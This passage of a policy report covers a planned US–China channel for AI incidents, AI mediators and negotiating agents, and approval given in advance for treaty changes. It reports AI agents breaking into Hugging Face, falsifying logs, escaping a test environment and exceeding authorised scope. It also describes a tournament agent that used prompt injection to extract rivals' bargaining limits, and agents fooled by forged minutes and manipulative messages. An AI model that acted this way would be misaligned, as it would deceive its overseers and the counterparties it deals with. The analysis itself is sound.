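| An agent enters systems in either country (Triolo) | Yes | No, the victim was in a third country | Probably not, since people directed the tool |
| Serious physical or economic harm (Chan) | Probably not | Probably not | Not on what is known so far |
| Research accidents and deliberate attacks (Sisson) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

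Under Sisson's broad definition, a country would use the channel either to explain an accident caused by its own AI system or to accuse the other country of an attack. A government that had ordered an attack could also call and claim it was an accident, and the other country would have no way to tell from the call alone.

### Who answers, and what they can say

Finance and trade officials negotiated the channel, and neither government has named the office that will run it. Triolo thinks it would need technical staff, either in existing AI safety bodies or in new regulators. Sisson thinks anything involving nuclear command systems should go quickly to the two countries' leaders.

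A direct line doesn't guarantee that the other side will answer. The American and Chinese defence ministries have had a direct telephone link since 2008. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his counterpart, and China declined the call.

Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what a warning would contain. The Chernobyl notification convention at least lists the facts a neighbour must receive. For AI, the most useful facts may also be the most dangerous to share. If an agent broke into a system through an unfixed security hole, describing the hole would show a rival's hackers how to use it. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well each side protects such information.

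A government also can't warn anyone about an incident it hasn't heard of. Triolo says each country would first need a rule requiring its main AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no such federal rule, though California requires reports to the state. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but that rule doesn't cover every way an AI system could go wrong.

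Even a strict rule would depend on what the company knows. OpenAI's report dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July and says the company found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. AI could shorten that delay, since much of the work is reading logs of what the agents did. But these agents had falsified some of the logs, and a foreign government would have to trust the company's reading of the rest.

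### The hotline of 1963

Journalists have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, which was actually a teleprinter link. The United States had suggested a direct link in April 1962, as part of a disarmament plan. During the Cuban missile crisis that October, the Americans needed almost twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. The two countries signed a memorandum creating the link on 20 June 1963, eight months after the crisis.

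The link was working on 30 August, ten weeks later. Engineers ran the main circuit by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio backup through Tangier. Each side gave the other teleprinters that printed its own alphabet. The memorandum's annex named the route and the equipment, and each government promised to deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader.

The AI channel took less time to agree than the hotline, with only about ten weeks between the break-in at Hugging Face and the announcement in Washington. But by 5 December, as much time had passed since the agreement as the hotline had needed to start working, and neither government had described a working link. The delay can't be due to engineering, because a secure line is far easier to set up now than in 1963, or to drafting, because the Chinese text on AI is three sentences long.

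The hotline memorandum did not define an emergency, and did not need to, since each leader could decide when to write. The two governments first made serious use of the hotline during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, President Johnson told Moscow that the American aircraft heading there were going to help the ship. This is close to the reassurance LaRoche has in mind, and it worked without any agreed list of incidents.

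A simple line between the two presidents' offices could do the same for AI today. Under Bessent's proposal, governments would also notify each other of incidents, so they would need to agree on what to report. Washington and Moscow took eight years to reach a similar agreement. In September 1971 they committed to notify each other at once of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and risk war. In 1988 they opened permanently staffed centres for exchanging notifications.

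### A ceiling or a first step?

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a panel that September's results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. The United States leads in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so both have a reason to guard what they know. Chan similarly thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

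On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad, and China threatened countermeasures the next day. After the meeting, it was still unclear what the channel for AI incidents would cover and how it would work, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. By 1 December the two governments were trading accusations over the risks to American firms in China (WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*).

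Others see the channel as a first step. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* recommends starting with information that neither side loses much by sharing and building up to real technical cooperation. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) wants the two countries to start with methods of testing models for extreme risks. It argues that China takes these risks more seriously than it used to, citing Shanghai AI Lab, whose own tests produced results that an Anthropic co-founder called similar to his company's. In his speech, Bessent also mentioned exchanging testing methods.

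Some Americans support the channel because they expect it to go no further than crisis communication. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* favours such communication, which would not constrain American companies, but warns against any drift towards enforceable limits. It notes that the Washington Naval Treaty and the ban on biological weapons also began as talks. These supporters would oppose the channel if they thought it would lead to the US–China AI pause that some writers propose.

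Shenzhen went ahead, which is some evidence that the channel can survive a dispute over chips. By contrast, China cancelled regular military talks on safety at sea in August 2022 because the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and the talks didn't resume until April 2024. In the week of the new chip rules, the talks took place as planned in Shanghai, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a similar standing forum for AI and find that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something practical from them.

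The AI channel so far meets only the second of these conditions, and it owes much to the good relationship between Trump and Xi. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen, "As long as you and I are in charge ..." Trump has two years left in office, and the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

McGuire is probably right about limits on AI itself, which would make each country lose ground in the race. But the two governments could each name an office and make a test call while giving up almost nothing. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. If their governments still can't say who answers the line some months after that, it will be hard to keep calling the channel a first step.

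### Dates by stage

| Stage | Washington–Moscow hotline | US–China channel for AI incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | American disarmament plan, April 1962 | Geneva talks, May 2024; presidents agree to new talks, May 2026 |
| Bargaining | December 1962 to June 1963 | 20 to 25 September 2026 |
| Approval | Signed and in force 20 June 1963 | Announced 25 September 2026; no vote needed |
| Build-up | Working 30 August 1963 | No named offices, staff or reporting rules by early December 2026 |
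| Revision | Duty to report nuclear accidents and satellite links, agreed 1971; staffed centres opened 1988 | None |

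## AI mediators, negotiators and drafting tools in tests

AI systems can already write compromise statements in seconds, and in one competition they bargained with one another more than 100,000 times. The parties in these tests were mostly citizens discussing policy or software agents bargaining over a chair. None of the tests involved governments negotiating a treaty, so the evidence on how much time AI could save diplomats is indirect.

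### How the Habermas Machine works

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested an AI mediator built mainly at Google DeepMind. They named it the Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that people who reason together under ideal conditions will agree.

A group of about five people considers a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person has five minutes to write a short paragraph in private. A language model then drafts many possible group statements from the paragraphs. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose the best drafts. The rule prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.

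The participants then rank the statements themselves and criticize the winner, again in private. The system uses their criticisms to write new statements, which the group also ranks. Finally, each person chooses between the winners of the two rounds. Participants never talk to each other, and they know that an algorithm wrote the statements.

Tests with parts of the system removed showed that the simulated election contributed most to its success. The small, older model that predicted people's rankings did better than a larger, newer model without special training for the task.

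### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in Britain. In one, 75 groups each had a member who acted as mediator, who had some training and was promised a bonus for writing the statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 per cent of the time. The machine's statements were somewhat longer, but people still endorsed them more strongly after an adjustment for length. However, the machine's lead was modest, and the human mediators were not professionals.

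People's views also moved closer together. Agreement, which Tessler and colleagues measured as the gap between the percentages for and against a proposal, grew by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23 to 39 per cent. Agreement didn't change when people only read each other's opinions. But views converged similarly when the human mediator's statement won, so the gain may come from mediation in general.

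Another trial brought together 200 people, chosen to match the British population, for three weekly one-hour sessions. Opinion moved in the same direction across groups on five of the nine questions. For example, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent. Opinion on Brexit, where views were most entrenched, did not change.

The AI took seconds to write a statement, while human mediators took several minutes. But a full round on one question lasted about 15 minutes, and participants spent nearly all of that time writing, reading and ranking. If a human mediator had needed five minutes for each of the two sets of statements, the round would have taken 25 minutes, about 1.7 times as long.

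*Habermolt* (2026) likewise argues that AI mediation in general speeds up the mediator's work but leaves participants with as much to do as before. It proposes giving each person an AI representative that takes part in the discussion for them. That would save a lot of time, but the people represented might not change their minds, since they would not have gone through the process that persuaded participants in the experiments. They could then reject a compromise their representatives had reached.

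### Larger groups and dishonest participants

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, consider what it would take to use such a system for real decisions. Their example is the American rules for allocating donated kidneys, which took 20 years to rewrite with the help of patients and doctors. They hope AI could make this kind of consultation much quicker.

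The 2024 experiments tested only groups of about five. For 1,000 people, Tessler and colleagues suggest seating ten at each of 100 virtual tables, finding common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Participants could check the statement at every level. UN talks already work a little like this, because regional groups often agree on a common position before they negotiate with others. A single statement for 1,000 people might be too bland to settle anything, and it would be hard to check whether the system had invented some of the opinions in it.

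The Habermas Machine also depends on people writing what they really think. Repeat users might learn to get a better result by exaggerating. In the 2024 results, minorities made up 29 per cent of groups on average, but the revised statements gave their views a weight of 36 per cent. This extra weight helps people who really disagree, but it could also reward a participant who only pretends to. The problem would be worse in treaty talks than among volunteers discussing the minimum wage, because diplomats routinely overstate their demands.

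Tessler and colleagues call AI mediation between states more speculative. The governments would have to agree to it beforehand, and they might use it only for the opening phase and leave the highest-stakes details to ordinary negotiation.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews philosophical objections to the Habermas Machine. Volpe argues that Habermas never meant consensus to be the goal of deliberation. This objection matters less for a treaty, where the purpose is an agreed text. Palomo Hernández argues that choosing the training data and what the system tries to maximise already assumes a view of what deliberation is for. Governments would probably press this second objection hard, because each would want to know who made those choices.

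### Tournaments of AI negotiators

In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues studied what makes a good AI delegate by holding a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for AI negotiators. Every agent ran on the same small OpenAI model, so only the instructions differed. Each agent negotiated with every other agent in three situations: selling a chair, agreeing a lease, and settling the terms of a job. The agents completed about 120,000 negotiations. According to MIT Sloan, the published version of the study covers more than 180,000.

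In the chair sale, one side's gain was the other's loss. The lease and the job offer covered several issues, so an agent could concede an issue that was less important to it in return for one that was more important. Vaccaro and colleagues scored agents on how much they won, how much value the two sides created together, how the other side felt about the encounter, and how few turns they needed.

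Agents instructed to be friendly got less from each deal than other agents did, but they reached more deals, so they did better overall when there were several issues to negotiate. Agents instructed to be domineering got more from each deal, but the two sides together created less value.

The agent that won the most for itself used prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages for the other model to obey. It tricked its opponents into revealing their bargaining positions, then pressed them whenever they offered less than they had admitted they could. The other agents rated it among the worst 4 per cent to deal with. The best all-round agent reasoned step by step before each negotiation about its goals, its limits and what the other side probably wanted. Its instructions guarded against attempts to extract this plan. It reached a deal in 81 per cent of its negotiations, one of the highest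 rates in the competition.

For governments, the most worrying of these findings concerns prompt injection. An AI delegate would need information about its government's limits to bargain well, and a rival that extracted it would have a large advantage. Newer models may resist prompt injection better, but attackers' models will improve too. A delegation could avoid part of this risk by having an AI system advise its human negotiators without exchanging messages with the other side.

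Later tournaments have tested agents under harder conditions. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) compared nine designs, from fixed rules to trained networks, and then tried nine language-model agents in the same market. One network trained only in one-to-one negotiations made far fewer deals when rival sellers competed for a limited number of buyers. The same design avoided this failure when it trained among rivals, but it then did badly because the data it received in use differed from its training data. Treaty negotiations have many parties and are never quite alike, so success in one-to-one negotiations is weak evidence that an agent would do well in them.

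*Cooperate to Compete* (2026) measured how often people and AI agents kept the deals they made with other players in a game of conquest. People kept about 65 per cent of their deals and the standard agents about 70 per cent, a difference within the margins of error. Agents told to negotiate aggressively deceived others more often. Both results come from a game in which betrayal had no outside consequences.

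These tournaments show that agents can bargain fast. The 2025 competition used a model cheap enough to run overnight. But each agent began with a clear statement of what its side wanted. Governments often spend months working that out, because ministries and industries within one country want different things.

### AI in delegations and governments

Climate negotiators face the same kind of overload that small delegations complained about in the pandemic negotiations. A session can have more than 120 agenda items and over 100,000 pages of documents. In July 2025 negotiators from nine African countries tried an AI system in Bonn that interviewed them with structured questions and summarised their answers to help them coordinate their positions. The World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* reports that the system cut coordination time by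 60 per cent and that 91 per cent of participants found insights they would otherwise have missed.

Both figures come from feedback after the sessions, and the people who wrote the article run the company that made the tool. Nobody compared the group with one that prepared in the usual way. The participants were also coordinating among themselves and had not yet faced the countries they disagreed with. Even if the 60 per cent figure is right, the effect on a whole negotiation could be small. In the pandemic talks, a 60 per cent cut in the first 29 months would have saved about 17 of the 65 months planned, making the process about 1.4 times as fast.

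The British government has built a tool called Consult that sorts the public's answers to official consultations by theme. In 2025 officials reported that it had sorted more than 50,000 answers about the water industry in about two hours, after which experts spent 22 hours checking the results. At one minute per answer, reading them all would take one person almost five months of full-time work. The tool saves time in preparation, but officials still have to decide what to do about the answers.

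The United Arab Emirates has made the boldest claim. In April 2025 its cabinet approved an office that would use AI to help draft laws, suggest amendments and track the effects of existing ones. Before the office had begun work, the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said it would speed up lawmaking by up to 70 per cent. The country's federal assembly is advisory and cannot block laws, so parliamentary approval accounts for little of the time needed to pass one. A country whose parliament debates and amends every bill could not expect the same gain.

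In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, asked ChatGPT for a bill to stop the city charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. He presented it unchanged, without telling his 35 colleagues that ChatGPT had written it, and they passed it unanimously. When he revealed this, the council's president at first called it a dangerous precedent.

| Tool | Claimed gain in speed | Basis of the claim |
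|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine | Seconds per statement, compared with several minutes | Measured in an experiment |
| Consult | 50,000 answers sorted in two hours, plus 22 hours of checking | Timed by the government that built it |
| Climate tool in Bonn | 60 per cent less coordination time | Participants' feedback, reported by the makers |
| UAE's drafting system | Lawmaking up to 70 per cent faster | Official forecast |

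The gains with the best evidence are in tasks that take up little of the time a treaty needs.

### Forethought's three tools

Forethought wants people to develop better tools instead of waiting for the market to produce them. Its *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that a tool for verifying agreements might prevent a disaster if it arrives even a few months before the AI systems it is meant to control. A company or charity can start building such a tool without anyone's consent, whereas slowing down dangerous AI usually requires many parties to agree.

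In later design sketches, Forethought describes three tools that bear directly on treaties. It considers fast facilitation the easiest. An AI system would privately interview between three and 300 people, map where they agree and disagree, and propose a decision. People would approve it or complain, and the system would revise it. This resembles the Habermas Machine with background research added.

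Automated negotiation would go further, with AI delegates bargaining through a neutral mediator that kept their information confidential. Forethought hopes such a system could find complicated bargains in minutes. It admits that nobody can yet make one secure enough for high-stakes use, or knows how to make a delegate reliably pursue its principal's deeper interests instead of telling the principal what they want to hear. When such a delegate may commit its principal is a separate question from how well it bargains.

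The third tool, confidential monitoring, is the hardest to build and would matter most for AI treaties. Two parties would jointly choose an AI auditor and agree on the questions it should answer. The auditor would read everything one party has, report its answers and how much it trusted the data, and then delete the data. A cheating government could give the auditor false records, so Forethought suggests starting with legal and financial audits, where mistakes would do less harm.

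The same tools could also help companies fix prices or a small group plan a coup. Forethought expects diplomats to adopt them more slowly than businesses, so it recommends building trust early.

The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours supports the idea more cautiously in *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*. It suggests that a few hundred people should work on such tools for now, whereas Forethought wants perhaps 30 per cent of everyone working on existential risks to do so. 80,000 Hours accepts that companies will build many of the tools anyway, but warns that the useful ones may arrive only after very advanced AI. That worry is reasonable for treaty verification, which has few paying customers.

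### Why some good deals fail at any speed

Even perfect negotiators would miss some deals that benefit both sides. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, no way of bargaining can guarantee that every worthwhile deal is made. Their result assumes that both sides are free to walk away, that no outsider adds money, and that each side will lie if it benefits from lying.

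A small example shows why. Suppose an object is worth either 0 or 80 to its owner, and either 20 or 100 to a buyer. All four combinations are equally likely, and each person knows only their own figure. The table shows the gain from a sale.

| | Worth 100 to the buyer | Worth 20 to the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Worth 0 to the seller | 100 | 20 |
| Worth 80 to the seller | 20 | No sale, since it would lose 60 |

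If every worthwhile sale happened, the average gain would be (100 + 20 + 20 + 0) / 4 = 35.

A buyer who values the object at 100 could claim to value it at 20. A system that completes every worthwhile sale would still have to sell it to him whenever the seller's figure is 0, which is half the time. It couldn't charge him more than 20, because a buyer who really valued it at 20 would refuse. Lying would therefore earn him at least 80 half the time, or 40 on average, so he will tell the truth only if honesty earns him at least 40 too. By the same reasoning, a seller whose figure is 0 must get at least 40, since she could claim it was 80.

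Half of buyers and half of sellers are in this position, so the system has to give each side 20 on average, or 40 in total. The sales produce only 35, so either someone outside must add 5 or some worthwhile sales must fail. The best possible system would let one in six of the smaller deals fail. Some choices of numbers avoid the problem when each side has only two possible values, but Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that it always arises when the values can fall anywhere within overlapping ranges.

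This calculation doesn't depend on time, so faster negotiators would reach the same failures sooner. A mediator that keeps secrets doesn't solve the problem either, because a party would still gain by lying to it. Forethought acknowledges this and hopes to make lying rarely worthwhile. An AI system could do more if it could check a government's claims, for example by reading its cabinet papers, but few governments would allow that.

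Bargainers also use delay to prove that they are not bluffing. A government that can't accept a clause can hold out longer than one that is pretending, so its willingness to wait is evidence that its objection is real. If AI made the rest of the negotiation instant, governments would still need a way to show that they meant what they said, and it would have to be hard to fake.

Most deals can still succeed under the theorem. In the example, the best system achieves 33.3 of the possible 35. States also deal with each other repeatedly and over many issues, so a government that is caught bluffing may suffer for it later. The loss could be larger in talks where each side knows little about what the other would accept, such as those between the United States and China over AI.

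### From citizens to states

AI's help with summaries and drafts should be as useful to diplomats as to citizens, but the finding that people change their minds probably doesn't apply to states. Participants in the British experiments spoke for themselves, and endorsing a statement had no consequences for them. A diplomat who finds the other side's argument convincing still has to follow instructions from home. The issues that delay treaties, such as who pays for vaccines or who may inspect whose bases, are also more like Brexit than prison numbers, because people have already taken sides on them.

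An AI mediator might still find compromises earlier than people do. Researchers could test this in the WHO talks on sharing pathogens before their deadline in May 2027. They could give a mediator the competing African and European models for sharing now, have it write compromise texts, and keep these sealed until the delegates finish. A test on past talks would be less reliable, because the AI's training data may include how they ended. If the delegates end up close to one of the sealed texts, researchers could ask them whether they would have accepted it months earlier. If so, AI could have saved those months. Otherwise, something other than the lack of a good draft delayed the agreement.

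## Approval given in advance: ship-safety rules and AI delegates

Even if a mediator found the right text early, it would still have to wait for each government to approve it. Governments can shorten that wait by approving certain kinds of change in advance and keeping a right to object, much as the ozone treaty's members did with their adjustments. Governments have regulated ships this way for half a century. The same approach could let AI delegates make or adjust agreements within limits people set beforehand.

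### Six amendments that never took effect

The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea sets minimum standards for building and equipping ships. Governments adopted one version in June 1960, and it took effect in May 1965, according to i-law's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, 1960*. In November 1965 a fire on the cruise ship Yarmouth Castle killed 90 people, and a year later governments agreed on stricter fire rules for passenger ships.

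Each amendment needed acceptance by two-thirds of the parties. Governments adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, and none ever received enough acceptances, according to *Conventions*, an account by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. The IMO blames the two-thirds threshold, which usually meant that an amendment needed more acceptances than the original convention had needed to take effect.

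In 1974 governments copied all six sets into a new convention, which took effect in May 1980. The fire rules took thirteen and a half years to become binding under the treaty, although the United States had already imposed similar ones on ships using its ports.

### How silence became consent

The 1974 convention introduced tacit acceptance for most of its technical rules. i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions* reprints the procedure. The IMO circulates a proposed amendment at least six months before its Maritime Safety Committee considers it. Two-thirds of the parties voting can adopt it, if at least a third of all parties are present. The amendment counts as accepted after two years, or after a shorter period of at least one year if the committee chooses, unless objections come from more than a third of the parties or from parties that own at least half of the world's merchant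 tonnage. It takes effect six months after acceptance.

Suppose the convention has 150 parties. Under the old rule, an amendment took effect only after 100 governments had filed an acceptance. Under the new one, it takes effect unless 51 object. If every government is content with an amendment but half never file the paperwork, it fails under the old rule and passes under the new one.

The IMO says amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months. After the attacks of September 2001, governments adopted security rules for ships and ports in December 2002, which took effect in July 2004, close to the 18-month minimum. The committee can also allow much longer. The UK government's *Amendments to the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* (2020) records that the committee adopted one set of amendments in May 2016 and set their acceptance date as 1 July 2019, so they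 took effect in January 2020.

If AI task horizons double every four months, they will double four and a half times even in 18 months. Faster drafting would not shorten the 18 months, because the treaty sets the waiting periods. Shipowners and shipyards use the time to prepare.

### What governments kept

Amendments to the convention's articles and to the general provisions in its first chapter still need explicit acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, and they bind only the governments that accept them.

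A government that objects to a technical amendment does not have to apply it, even if it takes effect for everyone else. But other governments may then refuse to recognise its ships' safety certificates on that subject, which can cause trouble in foreign ports. A government that only needs more time can exempt itself for up to a year, and the others must still recognise its certificates during that time.

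Silence is an imperfect form of consent because it can also mean that nobody read the amendment. Small maritime administrations are short of staff, like the small delegations in the pandemic talks. An AI system that read each proposal and told officials which of their ships and laws it would affect could make their silence better evidence that they agree.

### When a technical rule becomes political

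Tacit acceptance also covers technical changes to MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships. In April 2025 an IMO committee approved by majority vote the Net-Zero Framework, a plan to amend MARPOL. From 2028, ships would have to use cleaner fuel or buy "remedial units", and the proceeds would reward cleaner ships and help developing countries.

BIMCO, an association of shipowners, explains in *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) that the drafters relied on tacit acceptance and set fixed dates starting just after the usual 16-month wait. Several governments thought that raising money went beyond the scope of MARPOL, though the IMO's lawyers advised that the parties could decide to use the treaty for that purpose.

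When governments met to adopt the plan in October 2025, the United States and Saudi Arabia proposed explicit acceptance instead, according to Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions*. BIMCO thought this would have made it uncertain when, or whether, the plan would take effect. Before the committee could vote on the procedure, Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn. Governments voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year, with 29 abstaining or absent (King & Spalding's *Impacts of postponed IMO vote on global carbon pricing rules on shipping*).

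On 4 December 2026 the UN maritime agency again postponed adopting its plan to decarbonize ships, this time until October 2027, according to Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships*. Carbon Brief's *UPDATED* (2026) describes a weaker compromise text that may replace the plan. It would let companies invest in cleaner shipping projects, and earn returns on them, instead of paying into the plan's fund. The measures would start in 2029 at the earliest.

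Under tacit acceptance, opponents of a change cannot block it after adoption just by withholding their acceptance, so they have a strong reason to stop it before governments adopt it. Three uncontroversial amendments, including new limits on air pollution in the north-east Atlantic, were in the same package as the climate plan and stalled with it.

Tacit acceptance has survived, and BIMCO stresses that governments never decided to abandon it. But it seems to work only while governments agree that a change is of a kind they meant to delegate. A government that delegated decisions about fire doors may not feel that it also delegated decisions about taxes. An AI delegate given authority in advance would face the same objection.

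### Who can bind a state

Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969; English text on Overheid.nl, a Dutch government database), heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can commit a state to a treaty because of their office. Others normally need "full powers", a document in which the state names "a person or persons" to act for it, unless the practice of the states concerned shows they meant to do without one. A deal made by someone without authority has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it.

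An AI system is not a person, so a document naming one as a state's representative would have a doubtful legal basis. States could get nearly the same result in safer ways. Article 11 lets them express consent by signature, ratification or any other means they agree on. Two governments could therefore sign and ratify an ordinary treaty under which a message from both AI delegates, authenticated by an agreed method, changes a number in an annex. The delegates would then only be applying a treaty that people had consented to. Alternatively, a minister could confirm each deal before it took effect.

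Keeping a delegate's instructions secret would be risky. Under Article 47, a state can't disown its consent because its representative ignored a specific restriction, unless it told the other side about the restriction beforehand. But the other side most wants to know a negotiator's limits, so a government would probably have to disclose wide outer limits and keep its real target within them private.

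A delegate could also gain authority through habit. If a government spent a year honouring deals that its delegate had no power to make, others could argue that it had meant the delegate to represent it. A state also generally can't use its own law as an excuse for breaking a treaty. Article 46 of the Vienna Convention makes an exception where consent clearly violated a fundamental domestic rule on who can make treaties, but how this exception fits with the rules on full powers is unsettled, according to *Article 7 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*.

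According to the IMO, states began ratifying treaties after signature when messages travelled slowly and governments needed to check that their envoys had not exceeded their instructions. Faster communications weakened that reason, and many states now value ratification mainly for the time it gives them to pass the necessary laws. AI delegates would bring the original reason back, since a delegate could make a hundred deals before anyone at home had read the first.

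### Writing a mandate

Legislatures have given human negotiators limited authority before. In 1934 the US Congress let President Franklin Roosevelt cut tariffs by up to half in exchange for cuts abroad. The power lasted three years, and the government had to give public notice before each negotiation. Congress renewed it repeatedly, and by 1945 the United States had made 32 agreements with 27 countries without a separate vote on any of them.

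A mandate for AI delegates could use the same elements. One proposal is to cap the computing power used to train AI models, and governments would probably have to lower the cap as algorithms improved. The table compares the ship-safety procedure with a hypothetical mandate under which two governments' AI delegates adjust such a cap.

| Term | Ship-safety convention of 1974 | Possible AI mandate |
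|---|---|---|
| Scope | Technical rules outside the first chapter | The level of the cap and how to measure it |
| Limit | Two-thirds of those voting must adopt each change | Cuts of up to 5 per cent a month and 25 per cent in total before ministers next meet |
| Expiry | None | One year, unless both legislatures renew it |
| Time to object | At least a year, then six months before the change applies | 14 days |
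| Effect of an objection | Exempts the objector; enough objections stop the change | One government can cancel the change |
| Reserved for people | The articles and the first chapter | New duties, money, penalties, inspection rights, raising or ending the cap |

The total limit is necessary because small cuts add up. A 5 per cent cut every month would lower the cap by 46 per cent in a year, which perhaps neither legislature intended. The mandate lets delegates lower the cap but not raise it, because a cap that is too low is easier to correct than one that is too high.

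Under these terms a change would take effect 14 days after the delegates agreed on it. That is almost 40 times as fast as the ship-safety minimum, and AI task horizons would barely grow in the meantime. But most of the gain in speed comes from the rule, which human officials could use too, for example through a joint committee with the same mandate that met every month. AI would add the ability to review new evidence constantly and to handle many technical limits at once, which matters more in an agreement with hundreds of limits than in one with a single cap.

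People would still have to decide they wanted a cap, negotiate and ratify the treaty, and arrange inspections. That first approval would take as long as any other, so a mandate can speed up only later adjustments.

### Agents that buy and sell for people

Companies have begun to test how agents behave when they can commit someone else's money. In spring 2025 Anthropic let its Claude model run a small shop in its office for about a month. Claude did not take a customer's offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and the shop lost money.

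Later that year, reporters at The Wall Street Journal tried a newer version in their newsroom. One gave the agents forged minutes of a board meeting that had supposedly suspended the AI manager's powers, and the agents accepted them. The shop ended more than $1,000 in the red. The equivalent for a treaty delegate would be a forged instruction from its own foreign ministry.

In November 2025 Microsoft researchers and colleagues simulated a market in which AI agents for 100 customers could order from AI agents for 300 businesses. The customers' agents tended to accept the first offer they received, so replying quickly helped a seller 10 to 30 times as much as offering better quality. Manipulative messages also led some of the weaker models to send all their payments to dishonest sellers. A government with a fast AI delegate might gain a similar advantage over a rival whose delegate tends to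 accept the first offer.

A trial that Anthropic reported in 2026 went better. Anthropic gave 69 employees $100 each, and Claude agents interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then haggled with one another in an office chat channel without consulting the employees again. They closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the actual goods. In parallel runs, Anthropic gave some employees a weaker model. Employees with the stronger model got better prices, but both groups rated their deals about equally fair.

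That last result should worry governments with less money to spend on AI. They might not notice if their delegates lost steadily, and so might not object within 14 days. But the result comes from colleagues trading used belongings, who had little reason to cheat and lost only a few dollars on a bad deal.

### Staying within the limits

Any mandate assumes that the delegate will respect it. In September 2026 Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to solve the problem but still held the model back.

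Governments could depend less on the delegate's obedience by placing a short, ordinary program between the delegate and the other side. The program would refuse to authenticate any change of more than 5 per cent. Engineers can test such a program completely, which they can't do with a large AI model. It would have to run on a separate system that the delegate couldn't reach, because OpenAI's agents had already escaped from a test environment that July.

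A program of this kind can only enforce limits that someone can state exactly. It would not detect a delegate revealing its government's priorities in conversation, or accepting a harmless-looking definition that exempted a rival's main data centre. Limits on the size of a change are easier to enforce than limits on its meaning, which is a good reason to let delegates adjust numbers before letting them write clauses.

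### Mistakes at machine speed

In August 2012, faulty trading software at Knight Capital, an American broker, sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market and lost the firm more than $460 million in the 45 minutes before anyone stopped it. An AI treaty delegate with the power to act immediately could do similar damage. For example, it might retaliate over a false report of cheating, and the rival's delegate might then match the retaliation.

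A 14-day wait would prevent most such accidents, because someone would have a chance to look at each change before it took effect. It could not undo a leak if a delegate revealed its government's position. It also wouldn't help much against errors that both sides share. Delegates that run on the same model, or on models trained in similar ways, may overlook the same flaw. By contrast, when the Maritime Safety Committee considers an amendment, engineers from many governments read it independently.

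### When approval becomes a formality

British law gives Parliament 21 sitting days to object to most treaties before the government ratifies them. In the first 15 years after this rule became law in 2010, the House of Commons never used it to block a treaty. Ministers may have avoided treaties Parliament would reject, or members may seldom have looked closely, and the record is consistent with either explanation.

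AI delegates would make this harder to judge because they could propose so many changes. Suppose five officials each spend 30 hours a week reviewing proposals, and each proposal takes three hours. They can check 50 a week. If the delegates send 500 a week, the officials will approve most of them unread, and the right to object will offer little protection. The mandate should therefore limit the number of changes to what the reviewers can read. AI could help by ranking proposals, though the officials would then depend on one AI system to identify which of another's proposals need attention.

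A government could also test its reviewers during a trial period by planting faulty changes among the real ones and counting how many they caught. If the reviewers missed most of them, the government would know that its approval meant little and could lengthen the review period or narrow the mandate.

Advance approval is easier to defend when the people giving it can foresee what they are approving. Legislators who agreed to a cap and a maximum cut know roughly where the cap might be in a year. They would know much less if they had let a delegate make whatever deals served the national interest. A broad mandate would save more time, but a new government could easily repudiate deals nobody had foreseen, as Trump did with the Iran deal. A narrow mandate seems worth trying now for the technical upkeep of an agreement people have already accepted, starting with changes governments can easily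 reverse.

### Dates by stage

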